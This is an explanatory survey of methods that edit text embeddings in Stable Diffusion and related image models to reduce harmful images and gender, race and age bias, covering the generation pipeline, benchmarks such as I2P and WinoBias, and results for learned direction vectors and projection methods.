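# Controlling text embeddings to reduce harmful content and social bias in text-to-image diffusion models

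## How a prompt steers a diffusion model, and how harm and bias are measured

A text-to-image diffusion model produces a picture from a written description, the prompt. It starts with random noise and removes it in small steps until an image remains, and the prompt steers each step. Stable Diffusion is the best-known open example. Stability AI released it on 22 August 2022 and, as Willison noted in *Stable Diffusion is a really big deal* (2022), released all of it, so anyone with a powerful enough graphics card could run it at home. Researchers could also inspect and alter its parts, and much of the work on making such models safer or fairer has used the Stable Diffusion family.

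CompVis' *Stable Diffusion v1-1 Model Card* reports that the model's training images, which came from a web scrape called LAION-5B, include adult material, and that the model often treats white and western cultures as the default. The adult material leads to harmful content, meaning sexual, violent, hateful or otherwise unacceptable images. The cultural default is a form of social bias, meaning a skewed mix of genders, races or ages.

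Some methods for reducing harmful content and bias leave the model's weights unchanged and modify only the text embedding, the table of numbers that represents the prompt inside the model. Following a single prompt through the system shows why this can work.

### From a prompt to an image

Stable Diffusion 1.4 first splits a prompt such as "a photo of a doctor" into tokens (words, pieces of words and punctuation marks) and replaces each with a number from a fixed vocabulary. It then adds a start token and an end token and pads the list to a fixed length of 77, the format that *Learning to Prompt for Vision-Language Models* (2021) describes. For this prompt, the start token is at position 0, the five words are at positions 1 to 5, the end token is at position 6, and padding fills the remaining 70 positions.

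A text encoder then turns each token into a row of 768 numbers. The resulting 77 × 768 matrix is the text embedding. Stable Diffusion v1.4 uses the text encoder from CLIP, a pair of networks that OpenAI trained on 400 million captioned images to give each image and its caption similar encodings. This encoder stayed frozen while Stable Diffusion was trained.

Each row of the embedding reflects the tokens before it as well as its own, so the row for the end token can carry the meaning of the whole prompt. CLIP's training matches this row to the image. In *The CLIP Model is Secretly an Image-to-Prompt Converter*, Ding, Ding and colleagues (2023) blocked the denoiser's access to all the word tokens, keeping only the start and end tokens, and saw no loss of image quality. They then overwrote every row except the first with a single vector computed from a photograph, and Stable Diffusion produced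 variations of that photograph. These results suggest that blanking out the row for an offensive word should have little effect, because the later rows already contain its meaning.

The model works with compressed images. *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021) introduced this design to save computation. An autoencoder shrinks an image of 512 × 512 pixels, with three colour values per pixel, to a latent image, a grid of 64 × 64 cells with four values per cell. The latent image contains 48 times fewer numbers. The denoiser, which in v1.4 is a type of network called a U-Net, operates only on latent images.

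In training, the developers take a latent image, mix in random noise and have the denoiser predict what noise they added. The loss to be minimised is

L = E [ ‖ ε − ε_θ(z_t, c, t) ‖² ]

Here ε is the added noise, z_t is the noisy latent image at step t, and c is the conditioning signal, which is the text embedding of the image's caption. ε_θ is the noise predicted by the denoiser with weights θ. The squared double bars give the squared distance between the true and predicted noise, and E averages it over training images, steps and random draws of noise. Since the caption helps predict the image under the noise, training pushes the denoiser to use c.

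The embedding reaches the denoiser through cross-attention, which several of its layers contain. In such a layer each location in the latent image yields a query vector, and each of the 77 rows of the embedding yields a key vector and a value vector. With the queries, keys and values stacked into the matrices Q, K and V, the layer computes

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) · V

The product QKᵀ scores how well each location matches each token. Dividing by the square root of d, the dimension of the query and key vectors, keeps the scores from growing too large. The softmax turns the scores at each location into weights that add up to one, and the layer uses these weights to average the 77 value vectors. In v1.4, the prompt affects the image only through these cross-attention layers. Editing the embedding therefore changes everything the denoiser receives about the prompt, while leaving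 the model's parameters unchanged.

At generation time one more device comes in. A plain conditional prediction tends to follow the prompt only loosely. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, proposed training one network both with and without the condition and then exaggerating the difference. For v1.4 the developers dropped the caption in 10% of training cases, so the same denoiser can also predict noise for an empty prompt. Each step then uses

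ε̃ = ε_θ(z_t, ∅, t) + s · ( ε_θ(z_t, c, t) − ε_θ(z_t, ∅, t) )

where ∅ is the empty prompt, s is the guidance scale and ε̃ is the noise estimate that the step actually uses. With s = 1 the formula returns the ordinary conditional prediction. A common setting is 7.5. If, for one number in the grid, the prediction is 0.2 without the prompt and 0.3 with it, guidance at 7.5 gives 0.2 + 7.5 × 0.1 = 0.95. Small changes to c therefore have amplified effects. Ho and Salimans write the same rule as (1 + w) times the conditional prediction minus w times the unconditional one, so that s = 1 + w.

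Ho and Salimans found that stronger guidance improves individual images but reduces the variety among them. A mix of genders is one kind of variety, so stronger guidance could plausibly worsen social bias, but their experiments used ImageNet object classes and didn't test this.

To make the picture of the doctor, the software generates a grid of random noise and runs about 50 of these steps, using the same embedding in each. The early steps form outlines, and later steps add shape and colour. The autoencoder's decoder then expands the finished latent image to full size. Users can change the starting noise by changing a number called the seed, which produces a different doctor from the same embedding.

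### Harm in one image, bias across many

Methods for reducing harmful content and methods for reducing social bias both change the text embedding, but harm can be judged from a single image, while bias can only be judged across many. *Training-Free Safe Text Embedding Guidance for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Na, Kang and colleagues, 2025) defines safety as a variable that is 1 or 0 for a given image. People can look at a picture and decide whether it is acceptable, though they may disagree because of taste and culture. A single picture of a male doctor is unobjectionable, but there is a problem when 126 of 150 pictures show men. The survey *Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models* (Smith, Thirugnana Sambandham and colleagues, 2026) describes this kind of bias as a skew in the distribution of outputs.

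A correction for harm can push every embedding in the same direction, such as away from nudity, but a correction for bias has to treat different images of the same prompt differently. Pushing towards "female" on every prompt would only replace one skew with another.

The same set of images can show both harm and bias. In *Safe Latent Diffusion*, Schramowski, Brack and colleagues (2022) generated 100 images for each of 50 countries from prompts such as "japanese body" and counted how many were explicit nudes. Over 75% of the images for Japan were, compared with an average of 35%. Each nude counts as harmful on its own, but the association of nudity with one nationality is visible only when countries are compared.

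### Measuring harmful content

The usual test set, inappropriate image prompts (I2P), also comes from Schramowski and colleagues. It contains 4,703 prompts that real users wrote for Stable Diffusion, in seven categories: hate, harassment, violence, self-harm, sexual content, shocking images and illegal activity. The researchers searched Lexica, an online archive of prompts and images, for 26 keywords and phrases and kept the prompts behind the top results. Lexica matches search terms to images, so a prompt could enter the set without containing an offensive word, as most did. An automatic toxicity scorer marked only 1.5% of the prompts as toxic, yet 39% of the images that Stable Diffusion v1.4 made from the full set counted as inappropriate, with rates from 34% to 52% across categories. A filter for offensive words would therefore miss most of the prompts that lead to such images. Because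 the collection procedure favoured prompts that had already produced suspect images, the 39% does not estimate how often ordinary users encounter inappropriate images.

I2P tests a model on prompts from people who may mean no harm, while Ring-A-Bell is a tool for producing adversarial prompts, which are meant to draw out harmful images. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Responsible Diffusion Models via Constraining Text Embeddings within Safe Regions*, used it to build 95 prompts for nudity and 250 for violence, and Na and colleagues test on sets of the same sizes. A safeguard that responds only to familiar wording should fail on these prompts. In Li and colleagues' test, 97.6% of the images that v1.4 generated from the violence prompts without any safeguard counted as inappropriate.

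The tests rely on two automatic detectors because thousands of images are too many to check by eye. NudeNet finds exposed body parts, and Q16 covers a wider range of content. According to the supplement to *Safe Latent Diffusion* (2023), people in the United States rated Q16's training images from 1 (immoral or blameworthy) to 5 (moral or praiseworthy), and Q16 learned to flag those with an average rating below 2.5. Very few of the training images were explicit nudes, and Q16 performs poorly on such pictures, so researchers add NudeNet. The flagged rate is the share of images that at least one detector marks as harmful. Some papers instead report the share of images not flagged, called the defence success rate. Some also use different detectors. Na and colleagues, for example, use NudeNet alone for nudity and the language model GPT-4o for violence.

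Flagged rates include false positives, because Q16 is strict and marks many harmless images. Schramowski and colleagues estimated that the combined detectors' false-positive rate was roughly equal to the 9% overall flagged rate of their own strongest setting. A method that scores about 10% may therefore have little real harm left to remove, and a gap of two or three points between two such methods is hard to interpret. Papers also use different rules. Schramowski and colleagues counted only exposed genitalia as nudity and generated ten images per prompt, while Li and colleagues also counted breasts and buttocks and generated one image per prompt. Their figures for the unprotected model are still close, at 39% and 40%. Neither detector measures whether the mix of people in the images is skewed.

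### Measuring social bias

The standard test for bias uses 36 professions from WinoBias, a benchmark that language researchers built to study gender stereotypes. Li and colleagues generated 150 images per profession from templates such as "a photo of a [profession]". They generated another 150 per profession from a harder set that adds the word "successful", which tends to increase the bias.

CLIP then classifies each picture by gender or race. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), which introduced CLIP, describes the procedure. CLIP encodes the image and a text for each candidate label, then chooses the label whose encoding is closest to the image's. If the only labels are "male person" and "female person", CLIP assigns every image to one of two groups based on appearance. Stable Diffusion v1.4 also uses CLIP's text encoder, so the classifier and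 the model it measures may share some errors.

The counts go into the deviation ratio:

Δ = max |N_c/N − 1/C| / (1 − 1/C)

N is the number of images, C is the number of groups, and N_c is the number of images in group c (here c is a group label, not the text embedding). The numerator is the largest distance between any group's share of the images and an equal share. The denominator is the largest possible value of that distance, so the score ranges from 0, when all groups are equally frequent, to 1, when only one group appears.

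Suppose 126 of 150 pictures of a doctor show men and 24 show women. The male share is 126/150 = 0.84, which is 0.34 above the equal share of 0.5. Dividing this difference by 1 − 0.5 gives Δ = 0.68. The female share, 0.16, is also 0.34 from 0.5, so it gives the same result. Li and colleagues report the same average Δ for gender in v1.4 across the 36 professions, with values ranging from 0.13 for cooks to 0.97 for farmers.

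Δ doesn't show which group is overrepresented, so 126 women would also give 0.68. Even an unbiased model would usually score slightly above 0. If each of 150 images had an even chance of showing a man or a woman, Δ would average about 0.07 by chance. With three groups, Δ can look mild even when one group is missing entirely. For example, it is only 0.5 if 75 images show white people, 75 show Asian people and none shows a Black person.

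Smith and colleagues distinguish three notions of fairness in this literature: equal shares for all groups, shares that match real-world statistics, and equal image quality for every group. The deviation ratio measures the first. Smith and colleagues cite a study in which the prompt "engineer" produced about 10% women, although women made up 25% of the training set. That output scores 0.8. A model that reproduced its training data would still score 0.5, and whether this is a fault depends on which notion of fairness is the target. The formula also does not define an acceptable score, a gap that Smith and colleagues find in most of the field.

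### Measuring damage to ordinary images

A model can have a flagged rate of zero and still produce useless images, such as plain grey squares, so papers also report how a correction affects harmless prompts. These are usually captions from COCO, a collection of everyday photographs. The Fréchet inception distance (FID) compares the statistics of a large batch of generated images with those of real photographs, and lower is better. The CLIP score measures how well an image matches its prompt, and higher is better. LPIPS estimates how different two images look to a viewer. Na and colleagues use it to compare the images generated with and without the correction, and a small distance means that the correction changed the image little.

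FID and CLIP scores are comparable only within one paper. For the same unmodified v1.4, Li and colleagues report an FID of 14.30 on 30,000 captions, while Na and colleagues report 23.22 on 3,000. Their CLIP scores are on different scales. FID can also differ from human judgement. In Schramowski and colleagues' tests, it worsened from 14.43 to 18.76 under the strongest setting, but about 64% of the verdicts in their user study rated the corrected images as equal or better in quality.

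### Other places to intervene, and the age of the models

The text embedding is one of several points where developers can act. They can filter the training data, as they did for sexual material in Stable Diffusion 2.0. On the sexual prompts of I2P, 29% of that version's images were flagged, against 35% for v1.4. Developers can also change the model's weights so that it no longer produces a chosen concept, which researchers call concept erasure. They can intervene in the denoising process as well. Safe Latent Diffusion adds a third noise prediction, for a list of unwanted concepts, and steers away from it. A simpler technique, the negative prompt, puts such a list in place of the empty prompt in the guidance formula. Finally, developers can filter the finished images. Stable Diffusion ships with such a filter, but whoever runs the model can switch it off.

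Most published tests of these methods use Stable Diffusion v1.4 or its close successor v1.5, both from 2022. Na and colleagues chose v1.4 because earlier work had, which keeps results comparable but limits them to an old model. SDXL, Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX, released in 2023 and 2024, encode text differently. SDXL joins the outputs of two text encoders into rows of 2,048 numbers, so Li and colleagues had to retrain their correction to fit it. Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX add a different kind of text encoder, T5, and replace the U-Net with a transformer. These newer models still produce harmful images. Li and colleagues measured a flagged rate of 42% for SDXL on I2P, slightly above v1.4. When Na and colleagues gave the Ring-A-Bell violence prompts to unprotected versions of the newer models, only 4% of SDXL's images, 11% of FLUX's and 12% of Stable Diffusion 3's were rated safe.

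## Adding one learned direction to every prompt

At the ACM Web Conference in April 2025, Li and colleagues presented one technique for reducing both harmful content and social bias in Stable Diffusion. It adds a direction vector, a fixed set of numbers with the same shape as the text embedding, to the embedding of the user's prompt. For safety, the software adds the same vector to every prompt to steer the image away from harmful content. For fairness, it uses several vectors, such as one towards "male" and one towards "female", and picks one at random for each image.

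### The difference between two prompts

The simplest way to get such a vector is to encode two prompts that differ in one attribute and subtract:

d = E("a person wearing clothes") − E("a person")

Here E is CLIP's text encoder. Adding d to another prompt's embedding should put clothes on the person in the picture. Li and colleagues tried this for nudity and gender. The vectors changed both, but they also changed so much else that the pictures no longer resembled the ones the same prompt and seed produced without them.

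One likely reason is the layout of the embedding. In "a person", the end token sits at position 3. In "a person wearing clothes", position 3 holds "wearing" and the end token moves to position 5. The subtraction therefore mixes the idea of clothing with the difference between a word and an end token. In "a photo of a doctor", position 3 holds "of", and adding that mixture there has no clear meaning.

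The example words also carry their own associations. *Embedding Arithmetic* (2026) keeps the subtraction but averages it over several professions, so that associations specific to one profession tend to cancel out. When "mechanic" was the only source for the male vector, images of carpenters stayed 96% male. Two or four professions were enough to balance the genders, and ten kept the images closest to the profession in the prompt.

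### Learning the direction from the denoiser

Li and colleagues instead derive the vector from the denoiser's predictions. They take a base prompt such as "a person", with embedding c, and a target concept such as "a male person", with embedding c_o. They run the denoiser on a latent image z_t with and without the target concept as its prompt. As in classifier-free guidance, the difference between the two predictions indicates how to change z_t to make it look more like the concept.

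Bayes' rule gives the reason. If all concepts are equally likely beforehand, then

p(c_o | z_t) ∝ p(z_t | c_o) / p(z_t)

The left side is the probability that a noisy latent image shows the concept. It is high when the image is more typical of pictures of the concept than of pictures in general. The change to z_t that raises its logarithm fastest is

∇ log p(c_o | z_t) = − ( ε_θ(z_t, c_o, t) − ε_θ(z_t, ∅, t) ) / √(1 − α_t)

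where α_t is a fixed number that describes how much of the original image is left at step t. The denoiser thus doubles as a classifier for any concept that a prompt can express, and nobody has to label images or train a separate network.

The training target, ψ, is the guidance formula for the target concept, with a choice of sign:

ψ = ε_θ(z_t, ∅, t) ± w · ( ε_θ(z_t, c_o, t) − ε_θ(z_t, ∅, t) )

The plus sign leads towards the concept, the minus sign leads away from it, and w sets the strength. Training then looks for the d that minimises

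‖ ε_θ(z_t, c + d, t) − ψ ‖²

Suppose the denoiser predicts 0.2 for one number in the grid without a prompt and 0.3 with the prompt "a male person". With w = 2, the target is 0.4 for a vector towards "male" and 0.0 for a vector away from it. If "a person" plus the current d gives 0.25, training towards "male" adjusts d to raise the prediction towards 0.4.

Each training run generates an image from noise in the usual way. At every step, the software compares the two sides, updates d, and uses the new d in the next step. The safety vector needs 60 base prompts of the form "an image of …", which draw on a list of 20 concepts, including hate, nudity, theft and weapons. At 50 steps per prompt, that makes 3,000 updates. A fairness vector needs only ten base prompts, such as "an image of a person".

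The procedure uses no training images, unlike its closest predecessor, which later papers call IntDiff. A separate team, Li, Shen and colleagues (2023), introduced IntDiff in *Self-Discovering Interpretable Diffusion Latent Directions for Responsible Text-to-Image Generation*. IntDiff first generates 1,000 pictures of a concept, such as women's faces. It then trains a vector for 10,000 steps so that the denoiser can reconstruct those pictures from a prompt that omits the concept. The vector therefore learns what the prompt leaves out. It acts at the bottleneck of the U-Net, where the network's representation of the image is most compressed. Li and colleagues, who developed the image-free procedure, object that reconstructing pictures can also teach the vector irrelevant background, and that pictures of the opposite of "hate" are hard to find.

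Their own method doesn't require a list of opposites such as "dressed" or "wearing a coat". To steer away from nudity, it uses the base prompt "an image of nudity", the target concept "nude" and a minus sign in ψ. One could also learn a vector towards nudity and subtract it, but a test of IntDiff suggests that this works less well than adding a vector trained to steer away from it. On the 931 sexual prompts of I2P, Li, Shen and colleagues measured a flagged rate of 37% for the unmodified model, 30% when they subtracted a "sexual" vector and 22% when they added an "anti-sexual" one. They suggest that subtraction pushes the model in a direction that training never covered.

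However, every base prompt for the safety vector describes something harmful, and no term in the loss penalises changes to harmless prompts. Some other methods include such a term. *RespoDiff* (Sreelatha, Nag and colleagues, 2025), which also uses a single technique for fairness and safety, trains two modules in the U-Net bottleneck, one to pull the image towards the desired concept and the other to keep the denoiser's predictions close to the original ones. Li and colleagues protect ordinary images in two simpler ways, with a restriction on the shape of d and a late start.

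### Restricting the vector to 845 numbers

A direction vector for v1.4 could have as many free numbers as the text embedding, 77 × 768 = 59,136. When Li and colleagues trained such a vector, it often produced warped images. They suspect that the embedding space is so sensitive that even slight disturbances matter. Their remedy comes from low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a common way to fine-tune large networks cheaply. They write the vector as a product,

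d = BA

where B is a column of 77 numbers and A is a row of 768. That leaves 77 + 768 = 845 numbers to learn, 70 times fewer. B starts at zero, so training begins from the unmodified prompt, and A starts with random values.

In this form, every row of d is the same list of 768 numbers, A, multiplied by that row's number in B. All 77 rows of the embedding therefore move along the same line, and B determines how far each row moves and which way. The vector can't make unrelated changes to different tokens, which is probably how the full version damaged images.

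In a direct comparison, the full vector had a flagged rate of 0.14 on I2P and the low-rank vector had a rate of 0.12. On 3,000 COCO captions, the low-rank vector improved FID from 35.67 to 33.18 and the CLIP score from 0.2487 to 0.2545. The full vector was nearly as safe, so the low-rank restriction mainly improved image quality.

Training a safety vector took about 15 minutes on one A100, a data-centre graphics card. At generation time, the only extra work is adding the vector to the prompt's embedding, whereas Safe Latent Diffusion needs a third noise prediction at every step.

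### When to add it, and how strongly

The software replaces the text embedding P with P + βd, where d is the learned direction and β is its strength. Li and colleagues always use β = 1. In their example pictures, raising β from 0 to 1 changes the image gradually, so an operator could choose a weaker correction without retraining.

They also recommend waiting until step 15 of 50 to add the vector to the embedding. By then the outlines of the image exist, and the vector mostly affects what fills them. In their examples, starting before step 10 changed the content of the picture, and starting after step 25 had almost no effect. Some prompts were more sensitive than others. These findings come from looking at sample images, and they did not count flagged images at each starting step.

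Measurements on a newer model, FLUX.1-Dev, point to a similar trade-off. In *Spatially Gated Demographic Steering for Debiasing Multi-Person Text-to-Image Generation*, Thirugnana Sambandham and Schön (2026) added race and gender vectors to the model's text embedding. They ran the model for 21 steps, varying the step at which they started adding the vectors and always stopping at step 10. The intended race appeared for 72% of people when they started at step 2, 71% at step 4 and 48% at step 6, but the earliest start damaged the background most. Raising the vectors' strength from 2 to 2.5 on their scale increased the success rate for race only from 71% to 72%. At 3.5, the rate dropped to 44% and the pictures became visibly worse. Their vectors come from averaged subtraction and act only on the regions around each person, so the best starting step and strength won't carry over to Li and colleagues'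 method.

### Safety results

In safety tests on v1.4, Li and colleagues compared the added vector with negative prompts, Safe Latent Diffusion, IntDiff, ESD and SPM. ESD retrains part of the denoiser to forget a concept, and SPM attaches a small trained adapter for each concept. The table gives flagged rates on I2P and on the Ring-A-Bell adversarial prompts, followed by image quality on 30,000 COCO captions. Without a safeguard, v1.4 has a flagged rate of 0.40 on I2P, an FID of 14.30 and a CLIP score of 0.2626.

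| Method | I2P | Adversarial, nudity | Adversarial, violence | FID | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative prompt | 0.19 | 0.947 | 0.812 | – | – |
| Safe Latent Diffusion | 0.19 | 0.968 | 0.828 | 18.22 | 0.2543 |
| ESD | 0.18 | 0.537 | 0.740 | 17.34 | 0.2381 |
| IntDiff | 0.29 | 0.968 | 0.924 | 15.87 | 0.2632 |
| SPM | 0.34 | 0.653 | 0.720 | 14.77 | 0.2581 |
| Added vector | 0.12 | 0.316 | 0.116 | 15.13 | 0.2588 |

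The added vector has the lowest overall rate of inappropriate images on I2P. The rate falls from 0.42 to 0.09 for self-harm prompts and from 0.37 to 0.08 for sexual prompts. Shocking images remain the most frequent, at 0.18, and ESD does better on hate, at 0.13 against 0.17 for the added vector. Q16 probably flagged some of the remaining 12% by mistake.

The added vector's lead over the other methods depends partly on their settings. Li and colleagues ran Safe Latent Diffusion at medium strength. Its strongest setting had reached 9%, though under a narrower definition of nudity and with a larger loss in FID. The published IntDiff model combines only two vectors, against sexual and violent content, while the added vector was trained on all 20 concepts. It is fairer to say that the added vector matches strong safeguards on I2P with less loss of image quality.

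The gap is much wider on the adversarial prompts, where most of the other methods barely work. Methods tied to particular words have little to act on when a prompt consists of odd character strings that happen to encode violence, whereas the added vector shifts the embedding of any prompt. Of the 95 nudity prompts, 30 (32%) still succeeded, and with so few prompts the true rate could be nine percentage points higher or lower. Ring-A-Bell also built its prompts with an ordinary text encoder, without the vector. An attacker who knows the vector could search for prompts that still work after the shift, but Li and colleagues did not test this.

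The vector also works on top of other safeguards. Without retraining, it lowered the flagged rate on I2P from 0.19 to 0.06 for Safe Latent Diffusion and from 0.18 to 0.03 for ESD. With a vector retrained for each model, the rate fell from 0.42 to 0.16 for SDXL and from 0.14 to 0.05 for Stable Diffusion 3. The reduction was between 60% and 70% for all three models. Stable Diffusion 3's low starting rate applies to I2P, not to the adversarial prompts that Na and colleagues used.

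Adding the vector to every prompt seems to harm ordinary images only a little, with FID worsening from 14.30 to 15.13 and the CLIP score dropping slightly. But both measures are coarse. In *The Illusion of High Utility in Safety Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Yousaf, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) tested safeguards that retrain the text encoder. They used TIFA, a benchmark that checks whether an image has the right objects, numbers, colours and relations. One safeguard improved FID from 17.23 to 16.23 but lowered the TIFA score from 76.3 to 71.6, which means its images looked realistic but matched the details of the prompt less often.

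Yousaf and colleagues attribute such losses to a text encoder that has moved the embeddings of different prompts closer together. Adding the same vector to every embedding leaves the distances between them unchanged, so it can't cause losses in this way. The denoiser may still process the shifted embeddings less accurately because they differ from those it was trained on. A TIFA test would measure whether adding the vector causes such losses, but Li and colleagues report only FID and CLIP scores.

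### Fairness by random draw

For gender, Li and colleagues train one vector towards "male" and one towards "female". Before each image, the software picks one of the two with equal probability and adds it to the prompt's embedding. For race, it picks among "black", "white" and "Asian" vectors. This random choice comes from Li, Shen and colleagues, who used it with their bottleneck vectors. Their formula allows any set of probabilities, so an operator who wants images of engineers to match a workforce that is 25% female could pick the "female" vector 25% of the time.

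If every vector always worked, the draw would give equal shares on average, but a vector may fail to overcome the prompt's own bias. Suppose the "male" vector always produces a man and the "female" vector produces a woman 60% of the time. Out of 100 images, about 50 get the "male" vector, and all show men. Of the 50 that get the "female" vector, 30 show women and 20 show men. With 70 men and 30 women in total, the deviation ratio is (0.70 − 0.50) / 0.50 = 0.4.

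More generally, if the "male" vector succeeds with probability p_m and the "female" vector with probability p_f, the share of men is p_m/2 + (1 − p_f)/2, and the deviation ratio works out as

Δ = | p_m − p_f |

With two groups and a fair draw, the score measures how unequal the two vectors' success rates are. Two vectors that each fail 40% of the time would score a perfect 0, because their failures cancel out. The images would be balanced overall, but an operator couldn't rely on either vector to work for any single image.

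The table below gives the deviation ratios on v1.4, averaged over the 36 WinoBias professions. UCE edits the denoiser's cross-attention weights separately for each profession. The "successful" columns use the harder prompt set.

| Method | Gender | Gender, "successful" | Race | Race, "successful" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.55 | 0.54 |
| UCE | 0.26 | 0.46 | 0.30 | 0.38 |
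| IntDiff | 0.22 | 0.23 | 0.31 | 0.29 |
| Added vector | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.14 |

The race scores are not far above the roughly 0.07 that random sampling from a perfectly balanced distribution would give. The scores also do not get much worse when the prompt contains "successful", whereas those of UCE, which corrects one profession word at a time, get clearly worse. The vectors were trained only on prompts about "a person", but they also worked for professions that were not in the training prompts.

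The added vector's advantage over IntDiff is less certain for gender than for race. In their own paper on IntDiff, Li, Shen and colleagues report 0.17 for gender on the plain prompts, which is lower than both the 0.22 that Li and colleagues measured for IntDiff and the added vector's 0.19. For race, they report 0.23, still well above the added vector's 0.13.

Drawing one of the two vectors also works much less well for some professions than the averages suggest. For hairdressers, the added vector lowers the gender score from 0.77 to 0.32, so the two vectors' success rates still differ by about 32 percentage points. In IntDiff's own tests, the score fell only from 1.00 to 0.80 for construction workers and from 1.00 to 0.62 for nurses. If the "male" vector always worked for construction workers, the "female" vector must have worked for only one image in five.

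Li and colleagues also trained vectors for "old" and "young" and tested them on five professions. Before the correction, v1.4 showed almost everyone in the same age group. With the vectors, the mean deviation ratio fell from 0.95 to 0.14. Lawyers had the highest remaining ratio, at 0.28.

### Where one draw per image falls short

The random draw balances a large set of images but does not guarantee balance in a small one. Even if both vectors worked perfectly, a user who asks for four pictures of a doctor would get four people of the same gender one time in eight.

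Group scenes raise a different problem because everyone in the picture gets the same vector. Thirugnana Sambandham and Schön tested this on FLUX.1-Dev with prompts for two to four people, using the averaged vectors of *Embedding Arithmetic*. The deviation ratio for race, counted over all faces, dropped from 0.748 to 0.079. A second score, which runs from 0 when everyone in an image belongs to the same group to 1 when they are as varied as possible, fell from 0.524 to 0.285, so the balance across the collection came from making each image more uniform. Their alternative locates each person during denoising and gives each a separate vector. This raised the second score to 0.794 but balanced race less well overall, with a deviation ratio of 0.299.

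The same experiment is some of the closest evidence on whether fairness vectors work in newer models, because Li and colleagues tested theirs only on v1.4. On FLUX.1-Dev, the averaged vectors nearly removed the race imbalance, but they lowered the deviation ratio for gender only from 0.608 to 0.434, and the CLIP score fell from 0.321 to 0.236. On Stable Diffusion 3.5, the CLIP score hardly changed. IntDiff, which Thirugnana Sambandham and Schön had to rebuild for models without a U-Net, slightly increased the race imbalance on both. For this reason, a later paper, *Responsible Text-to-Image Diffusion*, moves the learned vectors into the attention heads of such models, and it reports much better fairness there.

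The random draw also doesn't depend on what the user asked for. Thirugnana Sambandham and Schön note that their system would alter a request for "four male doctors", and a drawn "female" vector would presumably also work against "a photo of a male nurse". WinoBias contains only prompts that leave gender and race open, so testing on it can't detect this problem. Li and colleagues give no image-quality scores for the fairness vectors, and their FID comparison covers only safety methods.

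### What CLIP can and cannot judge

These deviation ratios for v1.4 all depend on CLIP's labels. *Do Existing Testing Tools Really Uncover Gender Bias in Text-to-Image Models?* (Lyu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared CLIP's labels with human labels on 6,000 images from three newer models. Where people could tell the gender, CLIP's labels matched theirs for 97.45% of the men and 90.15% of the women. In about 12% of the images, people could not tell because the picture showed no person, no face or several people, but CLIP still assigned a gender to every one. Overall, CLIP's labels understated the models' bias by 4% to 9%.

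Errors of this size can't explain the main result, a fall from 0.68 to 0.19, but they could explain the difference between 0.19 and 0.22. If CLIP makes the same mistakes on v1.4, a set that is really 84% male would score 0.67 instead of 0.68, and a perfectly balanced set would score about 0.07 instead of 0. However, CLIP may make more mistakes on corrected images. The vector acts on the output of CLIP's text encoder, so it might add features that CLIP associates with "female" without producing a person whom people would see as a woman. Human labels for a sample of corrected images would show whether this happens.

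Thirugnana Sambandham and Schön found that CLIP classified race correctly for 95.3% of 1,832 faces and gender correctly for 99.9%. They had cropped the faces from generated images and named each group in the prompts, which probably makes the task easier than classifying a whole picture of a farmer.

The list of labels is a more basic limit. Li, Shen and colleagues chose "black", "white" and "Asian" because CLIP is relatively reliable on these, and Li and colleagues kept the same three. CLIP has to classify a Latino, Middle Eastern or Indigenous person as one of them. The draw is also limited to these groups, since every vector pushes towards one of them. The correction could therefore make all other groups rarer than in the uncorrected model, and the deviation ratio would still improve.

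Non-binary people are also missing from both the vectors and the labels. *A Large Scale Analysis of Gender Biases in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2025) gives two reasons for studying only men and women: current image models don't produce features that clearly indicate a non-binary person, and the automatic judges rarely assign that label. A third vector would be easy to train, but it is unclear what it should make people look like, since gender can't always be read from appearance.

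## Moving unsafe prompts by projection or by retraining the text encoder

Li and colleagues' safety vector moves every prompt the same distance, whether it describes a kitchen or a murder. Other methods make the change depend on the prompt. Projection removes the part of an embedding that points in an unsafe direction. Retraining the text encoder changes the embeddings of unsafe prompts and leaves those of safe prompts roughly the same. A third approach classifies the prompt and corrects it only if it looks unsafe.

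### Removing the unsafe part of an embedding

Let x be one row of the text embedding and w a vector of length 1 that points towards an unsafe concept. The product x·w measures how far x reaches in that direction, and projection subtracts exactly that much:

x′ = x − (x·w) w

For example, suppose each row has two numbers instead of 768, with x = (5, 0) and w = (0.6, 0.8). Then x·w = 3, and x′ = (5, 0) − 3 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3.2, −2.4). The result has no component along w, since 3.2 × 0.6 − 2.4 × 0.8 = 0. A row at right angles to w would not change, so harmless prompts with no component along w should stay intact. Researchers have applied the same operation to gender and race.

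One direction rarely covers a whole concept. Yoon, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *SAFREE*, encode a list of phrases such as "sexual acts" and "pornography" and stack the resulting vectors as the columns of a matrix C. The columns span an unsafe subspace, and the formula becomes

x′ = (I − P) x, where P = C (CᵀC)⁻¹ Cᵀ

Here I is the identity matrix, which leaves x unchanged, and P picks out the part of x inside the subspace. Without the inverse in the middle, the formula would subtract the shared part of two similar phrases twice.

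SAFREE applies this only to tokens that seem to trigger the unsafe concept. For each token in the prompt, it averages the rows of the other tokens and measures the average's distance from the unsafe subspace. The distance goes up if leaving out a word such as "naked" makes the rest of the prompt clearly safer. SAFREE marks a token when its distance is more than 1% above the mean for the other tokens. It then projects the marked rows and maps them back into the space spanned by the prompt's embeddings. This keeps them close to the kind of input the denoiser was trained on, but can bring back some of the unsafe component. SAFREE uses the filtered embedding for more of the denoising steps when the projection has moved the prompt further. It also weakens some features inside the denoiser.

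SAFREE needs no training, and an operator can block a new concept by adding a phrase to the list. Yoon and colleagues tested it on nudity in Stable Diffusion v1.4, using I2P and several sets of adversarial prompts. P4D, MMA-Diffusion and Ring-A-Bell are tools that automatically search for prompts that get past safeguards. The attack success rate, the share of such prompts that still produce a harmful image, fell from 98.7% to 38.4% for P4D, from 95.7% to 58.5% for MMA-Diffusion and from 83.1% to 11.4% for Ring-A-Bell. Projection alone had already reduced the P4D rate to about 42%, so the step inside the denoiser contributed little. On harmless captions, the TIFA score fell from 0.803 to 0.790. Each image took 9.85 seconds, about 45% longer than with a model whose weights had been edited in advance.

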